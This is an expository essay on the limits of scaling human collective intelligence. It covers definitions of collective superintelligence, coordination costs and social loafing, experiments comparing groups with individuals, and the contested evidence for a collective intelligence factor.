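# Coordination costs and the limits of scaling human collective intelligence

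## What would count as a superintelligent human collective

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems. Researchers measure it by the group's results rather than its members' abilities, so a committee of brilliant people that keeps making bad decisions has little of it. Psychologists and management scholars study it in work teams, and biologists study it in ant colonies and pigeon flocks. It has also entered the debate about superintelligence, which means intellects far more capable than any human. If machines may one day reach that level, perhaps groups of people could too, or could at least keep pace with machines, by adding members, organising better or using better tools.

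Members of a group spend time and effort informing, waiting for, checking and agreeing with one another. This coordination cost tends to grow with the size of the group. Process loss is the gap between what the members could achieve together and what the group actually achieves.

The word "group" may refer to a team, a crowd or an organisation. Members of a team interact, as jurors do when they argue over a verdict. Members of a crowd answer separately, and somebody then combines their answers, for example by averaging many estimates of an object's weight. An organisation divides work under rules, so most of its members never deal with one another. A hospital can treat far more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could, even if the surgeon doesn't know the pharmacist. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) treats interaction as the essence of a team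 and leaves crowds out of its review. The distinction matters because what helps a crowd can ruin a team. Averaging works best when people have not copied each other's opinions, but team members need to take each other's opinions into account to work as a team.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively smarter, roughly as people are compared with other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

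A collective does best at work that splits into parts that members can do at the same time, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter written for an online reading group. Adding more intellects or organising them better improves the collective. But a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so that their "indirect reach" is the same even though they are initially good at different tasks.

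Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is hard to meet. A group must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system", including every company, state and scientific field, so beating a person is not enough. It must also do so across "many very general domains", which rules out a group with one outstanding skill. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century and allowed that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. It is awkward that the same organisation could be superintelligent in one century and ordinary in the next, but a relative threshold makes sense if the hope or worry concerns power over contemporaries. A group would hold a unique position if it vastly outthought every other group alive, but not if it were merely better than its ancestors.

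Bostrom's case for reaching superintelligence through networks of people takes up about two pages. *SRG 4*, the same reading group's summary of the preceding chapter, outlines it. Connected people become more capable through better communication channels, better-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and mechanisms that aggregate information, and the internet as a whole might be the network that becomes superintelligent. History gives this some support, since writing, printing, currency, new forms of business organisation and population growth all made groups better at solving problems. Five years before the book, in a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom had already proposed raising humanity's joint capacity with more people, or a larger share of the existing population in productive work, and with better tools for collaboration. He added that machines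 might eventually take the leading place from biological brains. The argument shows how groups can become more capable, but it doesn't estimate how far better channels or incentives could take them towards the "vastly" greater performance that superintelligence requires.

### The human collective as a yardstick

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses human collectives to define machine superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Specifically, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. It should also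 be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With twenty thousand experts and a tenfold speedup, the system would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of labour within a year.

The DeepMind paper compares ASI with the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most capable member or through a group of the optimal size. This ideal assumes away most of the coordination problem. In real research fields, people duplicate work, quarrel over credit and recruit from whoever applies, so a machine could outperform an actual field or company and still fall short of ASI in this sense. Existing institutions also fall short of this standard, and much of the gap may be due to poor coordination rather than a lack of talent.

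The definition includes the year 2010 because better tools and textbooks keep making people more capable, so a bar set at "what humans can do" would keep rising. At the extreme, humans could perform any task at the level of ASI by building an ASI and giving it the task. Restricting people to old technology and a ten-year limit rules this out. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set this definition aside, partly because it puts the bar higher, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities. It could also lead readers to conclude that humans would be obsolete, although it would still take humans to get outputs from an ASI that humans find worthwhile.

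Because the yardstick is the best that a group with 2010 technology could do, such a group can at best equal it. To surpass it, a human collective needs later technology, most obviously AI. The DeepMind authors list several recent feats of AI, including the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A software firm with such a system might far outperform the same firm in 2010, but the margin alone would not show how much the staff had contributed. Anyone who calls a collective superintelligent therefore has to state which tools it may use.

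### Whether institutions already qualify

Some writers hold that superintelligent collectives already exist. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He argued that all of these have capabilities that humans lack on their own, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He pointed to Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese industry adopted after the Second World War. Factory workers who received carefully chosen information about the wider production process became better at improving their own step in it. The example also shows a coordination cost, since no firm can teach every line worker everything about a car and managers must guess what each worker most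 needs to know. Kuipers (2012) made a more modest argument that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents.

If the bar is one human being, human collectives are superintelligent at a large class of tasks. In an example from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the best airliner that Boeing can design is far superior to the best that one Boeing engineer could design. Such work divides into thousands of pieces, each small enough for one person to handle.

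Stricter bars are another matter. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he expressly denied that companies or the scientific community qualify. They are not intellects, he wrote, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain: nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. (A company can appoint a spokesperson, but then one is talking to a person.)

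Arbital gives two examples from games. A company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 could have fielded its strongest player, but it would probably not have played far above that player's level, and it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov likewise won his chess game against "the World", a large crowd of opponents who chose their moves jointly. The article also argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, so firms are often less shrewd than their cleverest employee, but it bases this on impression rather than measurement. A comment under AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* offers some support, observing that a company's share price commonly rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many outsiders had long recognised as a mistake. Another commenter replied that a corporation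 may do worse than a market, which draws on many more minds, and still be a powerful agent that we can learn from.

Adding people to a collective also does not make it think or react faster. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* observes that no workforce, however large, could write an operating system in one minute, and concludes that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the employee at the door reacts no faster than any other person would. Any intelligence the retailer applied to preventing theft went into its procedures and staffing months or years earlier.

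Today's institutions cannot qualify as a class under Bostrom's 2014 definition, because a collective superintelligence would have to outperform them. The DeepMind definition includes them in its standard of comparison, since tens of thousands of experts is roughly the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. Weyl thinks it matters more that a system monitors its own functioning and responds to information with an internal logic than that it completes a task in a human-like way. A church or a democracy may meet his criterion very well and still solve a given problem no better than its ablest member, so his usage does not settle how well a collective solves problems.

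In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), two University of Western Australia academics, argue that human intelligence is collective at its foundation and that groups can outperform even their most capable members when diversity, communication and coordination are present. They conclude that it is wrong to compare an AI system with one person, but they do not go as far as calling institutions superintelligent. The DeepMind researchers in effect accept this conclusion, since they chose collectives as their standard of comparison. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's further premise, that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, has not held up. One of the systems on the DeepMind list runs tournaments in which many AI agents propose and compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

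### What a group has to beat

The dispute over the word "superintelligent" rests on a simpler question of which baseline to compare a group against. Group advantage is how much better or worse an interacting group does than a stated baseline, and the same group can have a large advantage over one baseline and none over another.

The average member is the easiest baseline for a collective to beat. The best-member baseline is the result the ablest member would have reached alone. A nominal group is the same number of people working separately, whose results are combined afterwards. Comparing a collective with a nominal group isolates the value of interaction, because both have the same number of people. How hard a nominal group is to beat depends on the task. On a puzzle with one answer that anyone can check, it succeeds whenever any of its members does, so it equals its best member. In a search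 for ideas, it collects everybody's ideas and easily surpasses any one member.

Janssens and colleagues report that team researchers use "weak synergy" for a team that outperforms its average member and "strong synergy" for one that outperforms its best member. Their own overview lists a study of 18 groups of MBA students under strong synergy, but the finding it gives is that the groups judged more accurately than the mean or median individual, which is weak synergy by that definition. Two other experiments in the overview used harder baselines and had opposite results. At the University of Illinois, groups of three or more students beat the best of an equal number of individuals on problems with demonstrable answers, but pairs did not. At Yale, groups that brainstormed together produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone.

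Even within one study, whether groups outperform individuals can depend on the task, the measure and which individuals they are compared with. Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania and his co-workers found that groups were faster and more efficient than equally large collections of independent solvers on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. The groups also found better solutions than all but the best individuals.

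The best-member baseline assumes that someone can identify the best member beforehand, and often nobody can. A group that only matches its best member may still be worth convening if the alternative is to pick one person without knowing who is best.

### What more people can bring

*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantages of groups to their resources. A collective takes in more information than an individual, has more memory and processing capacity, and can act in more ways. For a group working on a problem, this mostly means more information and more people to do the work. A larger group is also more likely to include someone exceptional.

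More information helps in two ways. Different people know different things, which is why a trivia team answers more questions than any of its members. And when many people estimate the same thing, their errors partly cancel. If each error has variance σ², the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*, but only if the errors are unrelated. A hundred such estimates cut the variance to a hundredth and the typical error to a tenth.

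A larger group can do more work if its members can divide the work among themselves. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. They could not cure a single patient ten times as fast, because they can't divide that work in the same way. Specialists who each master one part of a job can also make things together that none of them could make alone.

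A larger random group is more likely to include someone exceptional. If one person in a thousand could solve a certain problem, a random group of *n* people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*, which is about 10% for a hundred people, 63% for a thousand and over 99% for five thousand. Adding people does not make any member more able, and if no one in the population can solve the problem, the probability stays at zero. This calculation does not settle whether many people could together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. The group must also recognise its solver and follow that person's lead, which it will not do if it averages everyone's answers.

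These gains are not automatic, because the resources sit inside separate individuals. One pigeon's memory of the way home helps another only when the first bird's flight reveals it, just as an engineer who knows of a design flaw must communicate it before a colleague can use that knowledge. Pilgrim and colleagues note that members must synchronise their work, that communication takes time and its burden can grow rapidly with group size, and that some tasks lose more from being divided and reassembled than they gain. Members may also want different things or leave the effort to others. Pigeons largely avoid that last problem because a bird cannot fly with the flock without adding its own sense of direction to the common course, whereas a committee member can attend every meeting and contribute nothing.

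## Checking whether the task rewards a group

Whether extra members help a group depends first on its task. Ten people can clear more snow than one, but ten climbers on one rope will probably climb more slowly than the best of them would alone. Anyone judging a claim about a collective should therefore look at the task before the people, because the task limits how much the group could gain even if its members worked together perfectly.

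### Steiner's types of task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), classified tasks by how members' contributions combine. On an additive task, the contributions add up, as in a tug of war. On a compensatory task, the group averages its members' answers, such as estimates of an animal's weight. On a disjunctive task, the group must choose a single solution, such as one member's answer to a maths problem. A conjunctive task needs a contribution from everyone, so the weakest member limits the group, as the slowest climber limits a roped team. The first three examples come from the encyclopedia article *Steiner's taxonomy of tasks*.

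Steiner called what a group could achieve with perfect teamwork its potential productivity, and he related it to the actual result in a short equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

According to the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a group's potential on an additive task exceeds what its best member could do. On a compensatory task, the group should do better than most of its members because averaging reduces errors. On a disjunctive task, it should match its best member if it recognises who that is. On a conjunctive task, it does only as well as its worst member.

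Adding people therefore has opposite effects on different tasks, even with no process loss. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who can solve the maths problem, but also someone who can't keep up on the mountain. If one person in ten is too slow, a random party of three has a 27% chance of including someone that slow, and a party of twenty has an 88% chance. Giving the weakest members the easiest parts can help, but only if the task can be divided.

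### Lost coordination and lost effort

The best-known measurements of process loss come from Ringelmann, who had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. For decades psychologists knew his work only through a short German summary from 1927. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the original article and identifies him as a French agricultural engineer who gathered his data in the 1880s. He mainly wanted to know how workers could best push or pull a load, and comparing groups with individuals was a side interest.

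*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives average pulling forces of 63 kg for one person, 160 kg for three and 248 kg for eight. Three people thus achieved 85% of the sum of their separate strengths, and eight achieved only 49%. Adding five people to the group of three raised the total by 88 kg, less than one and a half times what one person pulled alone.

Steiner attributed the shortfall to poor coordination. People who pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions waste some of their force, and a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who can get out of step. Groups of three, with three pairs, fell 29 kg short of their potential, and groups of eight, with 28 pairs, fell 256 kg short, a loss of between 9 and 10 kg per pair in both cases. If this pattern had continued, adding a ninth person would have reduced the group's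 total pull.

Later experiments found a less steady decline. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the rope pull with 17 groups of six male students, on a frame that kept their feet from slipping and held the rope taut. Pairs pulled at 91% of their combined individual strength, threes at 82% and sixes at 78%, so most of the loss came with the first two partners.

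Ingham and his co-workers then tested whether people pull less hard in a group. They blindfolded 36 students, one at a time, and placed each at the front of the rope. Behind him, the experimenters' helpers swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion but did not pull. Only one person was pulling, so coordination could not fail. The student still dropped to about 90% of his solo strength when he believed he had one partner, and to about 85% when he believed he had two or more. Latane and colleagues concluded that lost effort explained virtually all of the decline in this version of the task. That seems a little strong for groups of six, since the real groups lost 22 percentage points and the sham groups lost 14. However, the two studies used different procedures, so one loss cannot be subtracted exactly from the other.

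Latane's team called the drop in effort social loafing and looked for it in shouting and clapping. Compared with people who made noise alone, each person produced 71% as much sound pressure in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. These figures are weaker evidence of loafing than they seem, because the pressure of several unsynchronised sounds of equal strength grows only with the square root of their number. People who shouted at full effort would have produced 71%, 50% and 41%.

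The second shouting experiment is better evidence. Students wore blindfolds and headphones, and on some trials a student shouted alone while believing that others were shouting with him. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they thought they had one partner, and at 74% when they thought they had five. Real pairs reached 66%, and real groups of six reached 36%. Latané and colleagues attributed half of the loss to loafing and half to poor coordination. That fits the pairs well, but in the groups of six, loafing accounts for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost.

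*Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, reports that people loaf more when they believe that nobody can identify their contribution, that the group can do without it, or that others will free-ride on it. A manager can address the first of these by recording who did what. Coordination loss is harder to remove because it occurs even when everyone works as hard as they can. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, a study of ants that carry loads together, cites experiments in which ant-like robots cleaned a surface. Larger groups of robots got in each other's way more and cleaned less per robot, even though robots don't loaf.

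### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

Pulling and shouting are among the simplest group tasks. *The Task Space*, a recent paper by Hu and colleagues in *Management Science*, compares a much wider range. The researchers collected 102 tasks from published research and described each by 24 features taken from five older classifications. Most of the features are questions, such as whether the task has an objectively correct solution, whether members can usefully work on separate parts, and whether the others would recognise the correct answer if someone explained it. A panel of 121 online workers answered the questions for 23 features, and the researchers coded the remaining one. The averaged answers give each task a position in a 24-dimensional space, where similar tasks lie close together.

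For the experiment, Hu's team chose 20 of these tasks, including unscrambling words, typing, writing advertisements, judging moral dilemmas and playing the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Each had an easy, a medium and a hard version. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone and the rest formed 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. The researchers randomly drew nominal groups of the same size from the people who had worked alone. They then compared each real group with the best member of the nominal group and with a random member.

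Depending on the conditions, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. They outperformed a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size. They outperformed the best individual on only five tasks and in 26% of the combinations.

The strongest predictor of group advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. When one member unscrambles a word, the others can see at once that it is right and move on. Tasks that needed creative ideas or could be divided among members also tended to favor groups, while uncertainty about whether a solution would work predicted the opposite. Groups that built words from letters outperformed their best individuals, but groups that wrote advertisements did not, although raters judged the two tasks about equally creative. Anyone can check that a word exists,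 whereas the advertisement writers got caught up in discussing whether their text was appealing. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they pool different perspectives, but that this process is very inefficient and can lead to conflict. This matters for claims about superintelligent collectives because many government and company decisions have no answer that anyone can check at the time.

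The features also helped to predict results on new tasks. Hu's team measured group advantage as the ratio of the group's score to the individual's, fitted a statistical model to 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. For the comparison with the best individual, the model's typical error was 0.28. A model based on an influential older set of task types had an error of 0.37, no better than predicting the average every time. However, the test covered only five tasks, and the researchers could not vary one feature of a task while holding the others fixed, so the apparent effect of a demonstrable answer may be partly due to something else. All the tasks were short and needed little training.

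Increasing group size from three to six helped on some tasks but not on others. Its effect on the comparison with the best individual is hard to interpret because the best of six people is usually more capable than the best of three, so a group of six has to perform better to keep the same advantage.

### Making one task more complex

The effect of difficulty also varied by task. As Whac-a-Mole got harder, groups did worse relative to individuals. But when a puzzle about assigning students to rooms got harder, groups did better, at least relative to a random individual.

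The room puzzle comes from *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021), which reports the experiment by Watts and his co-workers in which groups had a speed advantage only on complex tasks. Participants assign students to rooms, which each student values differently. They try to maximize the total value while obeying rules, such as that two particular students may not share a room. An easy puzzle has six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers could therefore raise the complexity without changing the kind of task, and rank the puzzles by how long a computer program took to find the best solution.

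First, 1,200 people each solved five puzzles alone, to measure their skill. In the second phase, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals solved five more, with up to ten minutes for each puzzle. Group members could exchange text messages. Almaatouq and colleagues compared the groups with single members of equally large nominal groups, chosen either at random or for being the highest-scoring, the fastest or the most efficient in the first phase. Choosing the best member by earlier performance gives a more practical baseline than the one in the Task Space experiment, because a manager assigning a job to one person can only go by past results.

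Groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen member at every level of complexity, but slightly worse ones than their highest scorer. They were faster than both of these members on complex puzzles, and on the most complex puzzle they matched the fastest member. Almaatouq's team also measured the gains from interaction separately from the process losses. The losses were larger than the gains on simple puzzles but smaller on complex ones, with the change coming at intermediate complexity.

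CSSLab, a research laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that as the puzzles became more complex, the gain in speed outweighed the loss in solution quality. That conclusion depends on measuring efficiency as the score divided by the time taken. Most scores lay between 80% and 100% of the maximum, while times ranged from one minute to ten, so differences in efficiency mainly reflect speed. A team planning emergency supplies might accept a worse solution to get it sooner, but a team designing a bridge probably would not.

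Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, gave similar puzzles to 85 people, most of them students, who worked alone or in groups of three over a video call. The study builds on cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory. A group can spread a demanding task over several memories, but its members must then put effort into coordinating, which the theory calls transaction costs. Groups scored 100% on the easy puzzles and 90% on the hard ones, while individuals scored 94% on both. Groups and individuals reported about the same mental effort.

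The study's abstract concludes that collaboration reduced performance on the complex puzzles, the reverse of what one might expect from the 2021 experiment. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.052), and even that p-value overstates the evidence. Each group condition had 21 people in seven groups, and the analysis counted the three members of a group as separate cases although they had agreed on one joint answer. The hard puzzles, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, were also much easier than the hardest ones in 2021. Most importantly, complexity had helped the 2021 groups in speed, which Nederhand and colleagues did not measure.

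### Teams of up to 32

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with groups much larger than six. Online workers used 1,567 Twitter messages to map the damage from Typhoon Pablo, which struck the Philippines in 2012. They had to find messages about specific damage, classify and locate each event, and check one another's reports. They could do much of this in parallel, but many messages described the same flooded road or broken bridge, so they also had to avoid duplicates and settle contradictions.

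The 47 teams had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 members and one hour to work. Workers' pay depended on their own active time and their team's performance. Mao and colleagues scored each map against 49 events they had verified. The score combined the share of reported events that were correct with the share of the 49 that the team found.

Despite the incentives, people in the largest teams each put in about 30% less effort than people who worked alone. They also moved to easier jobs, spending about half as much of their effort on classifying events and more on deleting irrelevant messages, which often took a single click. But they collaborated more, and a typical event in the largest teams drew on the work of more than two people.

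Team output rose with the number of person-hours. Each extra hour appeared to add less than the one before, though this slowdown was not statistically significant. Total output never fell as teams grew, unlike in late software projects, where adding people supposedly reduces it. Many workers in the larger teams still complained that there were too many people to coordinate, and wrongly thought that smaller teams would have done better.

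Mao's team built nominal groups by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone, to see what interaction had contributed. The pooled reports generally scored higher than small teams. With 16 or more members, the real teams scored higher, averaging 0.535 against 0.348 out of a possible 1. Each person added to a pool made both correct and incorrect reports of an event more likely, and the pool kept both. Team members could see and correct each other's entries. The comparison includes only eight large teams, and nobody cleaned up the pooled reports. One competent editor might have narrowed the gap by merging duplicates and deleting errors.

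### How to recognise a spurious group advantage

Members' impressions of how well they did are a poor guide. According to a textbook from BCcampus, people who brainstorm in a group report having been more productive than people who work alone, even when the group has not done especially well. The choice of baseline can mislead just as badly. If Hu and colleagues had compared their groups only with an average individual, they would have found a group advantage almost everywhere.

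A second warning sign is the lack of a nominal group. Suppose one person in three can solve a certain puzzle. A random group of three then contains at least one solver about 70% of the time. If groups of three solve the puzzle 70% of the time and individuals 33% of the time, the discussion has done no more than let the solver share the answer.

The nominal group must also combine its members' work in a way that suits the task. One creative task in the Task Space experiment asked for ways of sorting foods into categories, and groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in the nominal group. Three people who worked separately and pooled their lists could have produced up to three times as many ideas as that individual, less any duplicates. The result is therefore compatible with the Yale finding on brainstorming.

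Finally, a comparison can leave out person-hours. Mao and colleagues counted them because some workers arrived late or stopped working, so a team of 32 rarely had 32 people working. Person-hours also matter to the speed result for the room puzzles, because a group of three that finishes the hardest puzzle as quickly as its fastest member uses three times that person's labour. The extra labour may be worthwhile when a deadline is close. Otherwise, three people that fast could have solved three puzzles in the same time by working separately.

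## Measuring a group's general ability: the collective intelligence factor

An experiment on one task, or even on twenty, leaves open whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything, as some people seem to be. The advantage of groups over individuals varies a great deal from task to task, but the same groups could still do best each time. The question matters for claims about superintelligence because Bostrom's definition requires a collective to excel across many general domains. Janssens and colleagues describe the search for a general ability and the work on synergy as the two main streams of research on collective intelligence in teams.

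In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. The g factor, or factor of general intelligence, summarises this tendency in a single number. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, proposed a counterpart for groups, the c factor, and looked for it with the statistical methods used in intelligence testing.

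### How researchers extract a c factor

Researchers give the same battery of tasks to many groups. They put the scores on a common scale, so they can compare words typed with puzzles solved, and then correlate every pair of tasks across the groups. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tasks rise and fall in exact step, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means groups that do well on one task tend to do badly on the other. Factor analysis then finds the weighted total of the task scores that captures the most variation between groups. This is the first factor, and a group's weighted total is its c score.

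The tasks should call for different kinds of teamwork. *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley's chapter for the OECD, describes an online battery with four kinds of task. Groups generate ideas, choose answers (by unscrambling words or filling in a Sudoku, for instance), negotiate between conflicting interests, and carry out a coordinated job, such as retyping a text into a shared document without typing over one another. In one of the negotiation tasks, each member picks a number without talking to the others, and the payoff depends on that number and on the lowest number anyone picked. High numbers pay best, but only if everyone trusts the others to choose high.

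Suppose that a large number of groups take four tasks, and that their scores have these invented correlations:

| | Puzzles | Brainstorming | Planning | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Brainstorming | 0.28 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Planning | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Typing | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1 |

On the common scale each task has a variance of 1, so the four tasks have a total variance of 4. Every row of the table adds up to 1.72. Because the row totals are equal, the best weighting treats the tasks equally, and the row total is the variance that the first factor accounts for. That is 1.72 out of 4, or 43%. The next factor, which is based on the variation the first doesn't explain, accounts for 21%.

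"43% of variance" therefore means that a group's c score accounts, on average, for 43% of the differences between groups on each task. This figure overstates how much the tasks have in common, for two reasons. First, four unrelated tasks would still give a first factor of 25%, since each would supply a quarter of the variance, so 43% should be compared with 25%, not zero. Second, each task is included in the c score that is used to explain it. A stricter calculation, which counts only the variance that tasks share with one another, gives 24% for this table. A group's score on one task would predict very little about its score on another, because a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

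Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, set out the conditions that the 2010 paper adopted from intelligence research. The first factor should explain 30–50% of the variance, the usual range for tests of individuals, and at least twice as much as the next factor. It should have no other plausible explanation, such as the intelligence of the individual members. The correlations between tasks should be mostly positive, and a useful c score should predict how well the group does on a task outside the battery. The invented table meets the conditions on variance and correlations, but checking the others would require data on the members and on a further task.

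### The 2010 experiments

Woolley's team ran two studies with 699 people in 192 groups. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip with a shared car and typed a text together. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variance and the next 18%. On a stricter calculation, the first explained 31%.

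A group's c score in this study largely measured how well it solved puzzles and typed. The score correlated at 0.86 with puzzle-solving and 0.80 with typing, but only at 0.42 with moral judgments and 0.38 with brainstorming. Squaring these correlations shows that the factor accounted for 74% of the differences between groups in puzzle-solving and 14% of those in brainstorming. The published figure of 43% is the average over all five tasks.

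Each group then played checkers against a computer. The c score correlated with the result at 0.52, while the average intelligence of the members (0.18) and the intelligence of the ablest member (0.13) did not predict it significantly. This was the paper's most striking result, because checkers was not part of the battery. The estimate is rough because there were only 40 groups, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.72. The typing score alone correlated with the checkers result at 0.44, so the other four tasks did not add much.

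In the second study, which tested 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variance in scores and the second explained 20%. The further task was to design a house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict building rules. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence predicted the result (a correlation of 0.33). Among groups, the c score significantly predicted the result, but the members' average intelligence did not.

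Across both studies, the c score correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, since a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Assigning people to groups at random may have contributed to this, because the averages of random groups vary less than individual scores. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9, so differences in average intelligence can explain less of the variation in c scores.

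Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the c score. Three other things did:

- Social perceptiveness had a correlation of 0.26. The researchers measured it with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.
- Unequal turn-taking had a correlation of −0.41, so groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse. This figure comes from the subset of groups that wore badges recording who spoke.
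- The share of women had a correlation of 0.23. The women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test than the men, and this appeared to account for most of the link.

When Woolley and her colleagues analyzed the three predictors together, only social perceptiveness remained statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.05). None of this shows that making a group take turns would make it more capable. People may well share the conversation more evenly because the work is going well.

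Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, tested 32 groups of four face to face and 36 by text chat. A large first factor appeared in both settings. Social perceptiveness, measured by the eyes test, predicted this factor as well online as face to face, even though online members couldn't see each other's eyes, so the test probably measures something broader than reading faces.

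### Groups in other researchers' hands

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, also studied groups that worked online and found no c factor. They advised managers not to assume that a group that does well on one type of task will do well on others. According to Rowe and colleagues' review, the study had 86 groups and only three tasks, which were increasing tourism in a town, choosing between college applicants and planning a shopping trip. The first factor explained 42% of the variance, almost exactly as much as in 2010, but it would explain at least 33% even if the three tasks were unrelated. Half of the correlations between tasks were not positive. A fourth task, running an imaginary candy factory, correlated with the other three at only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15.

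The percentage of variance explained by the first factor is a poor test of whether a c factor exists if used on its own. In the 2021 review, it averaged 43% across the samples that reported it, and it varied little whether or not the researchers concluded that a c factor existed.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, reached a different negative result in three studies with 312 people. They did find a strong common factor, and every pair of tasks correlated positively, but individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ. On this account, a group's general ability is mostly the general ability of its members.

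Individual intelligence explains 2% of the differences between groups in the 2010 paper and 80% in Bates and Gupta's, partly for statistical reasons. Bates and Gupta's model relates individual IQ to the underlying factor after removing the noise in each task, while the 2010 correlation uses c scores that still contain that noise. The choice of tasks also matters. Bates and Gupta used several that psychologists had long used to measure individual intelligence, such as filling in missing letters and reasoning about patterns. Such tasks favour groups of people who are good at intelligence tests, whereas typing and brainstorming depend more on other factors.

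Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, questioned the factor itself. They reanalysed six published samples with 487 groups in total and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also suspected two statistical artifacts. First, if a few groups put little effort into every task, they score badly on all of them, and this alone makes the scores correlate across tasks. Second, what looks like a property of the group may reflect differences in its members' individual abilities.

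Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support the claim of inflated correlations and that their critics had misinterpreted the weak links between the factor and some tasks, but they agreed that the measures needed improvement. Rowe's review also partly answers the criticism about weak links. Across eight samples (two of them combined), the c factor explained on average about 30% of the variance in each task, on the strict calculation. The g factor also explained 30% when 85 people took an established individual intelligence test, so rejecting c for this reason would mean rejecting much of the research on g as well.

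Effort is harder to dismiss, and it may not be an artifact. A manager trying to predict which team will do well next month would want to know which one works hard at everything. But if c scores mainly reflected who was still paying attention in the fifth hour of a laboratory session, they would be a poor measure of how well a group can think.

### Why the replications divide by author

The 2021 review covers 14 studies with 19 samples and 1,359 groups. Seven of the samples came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the c factor failed at least partly, while all the others succeeded.

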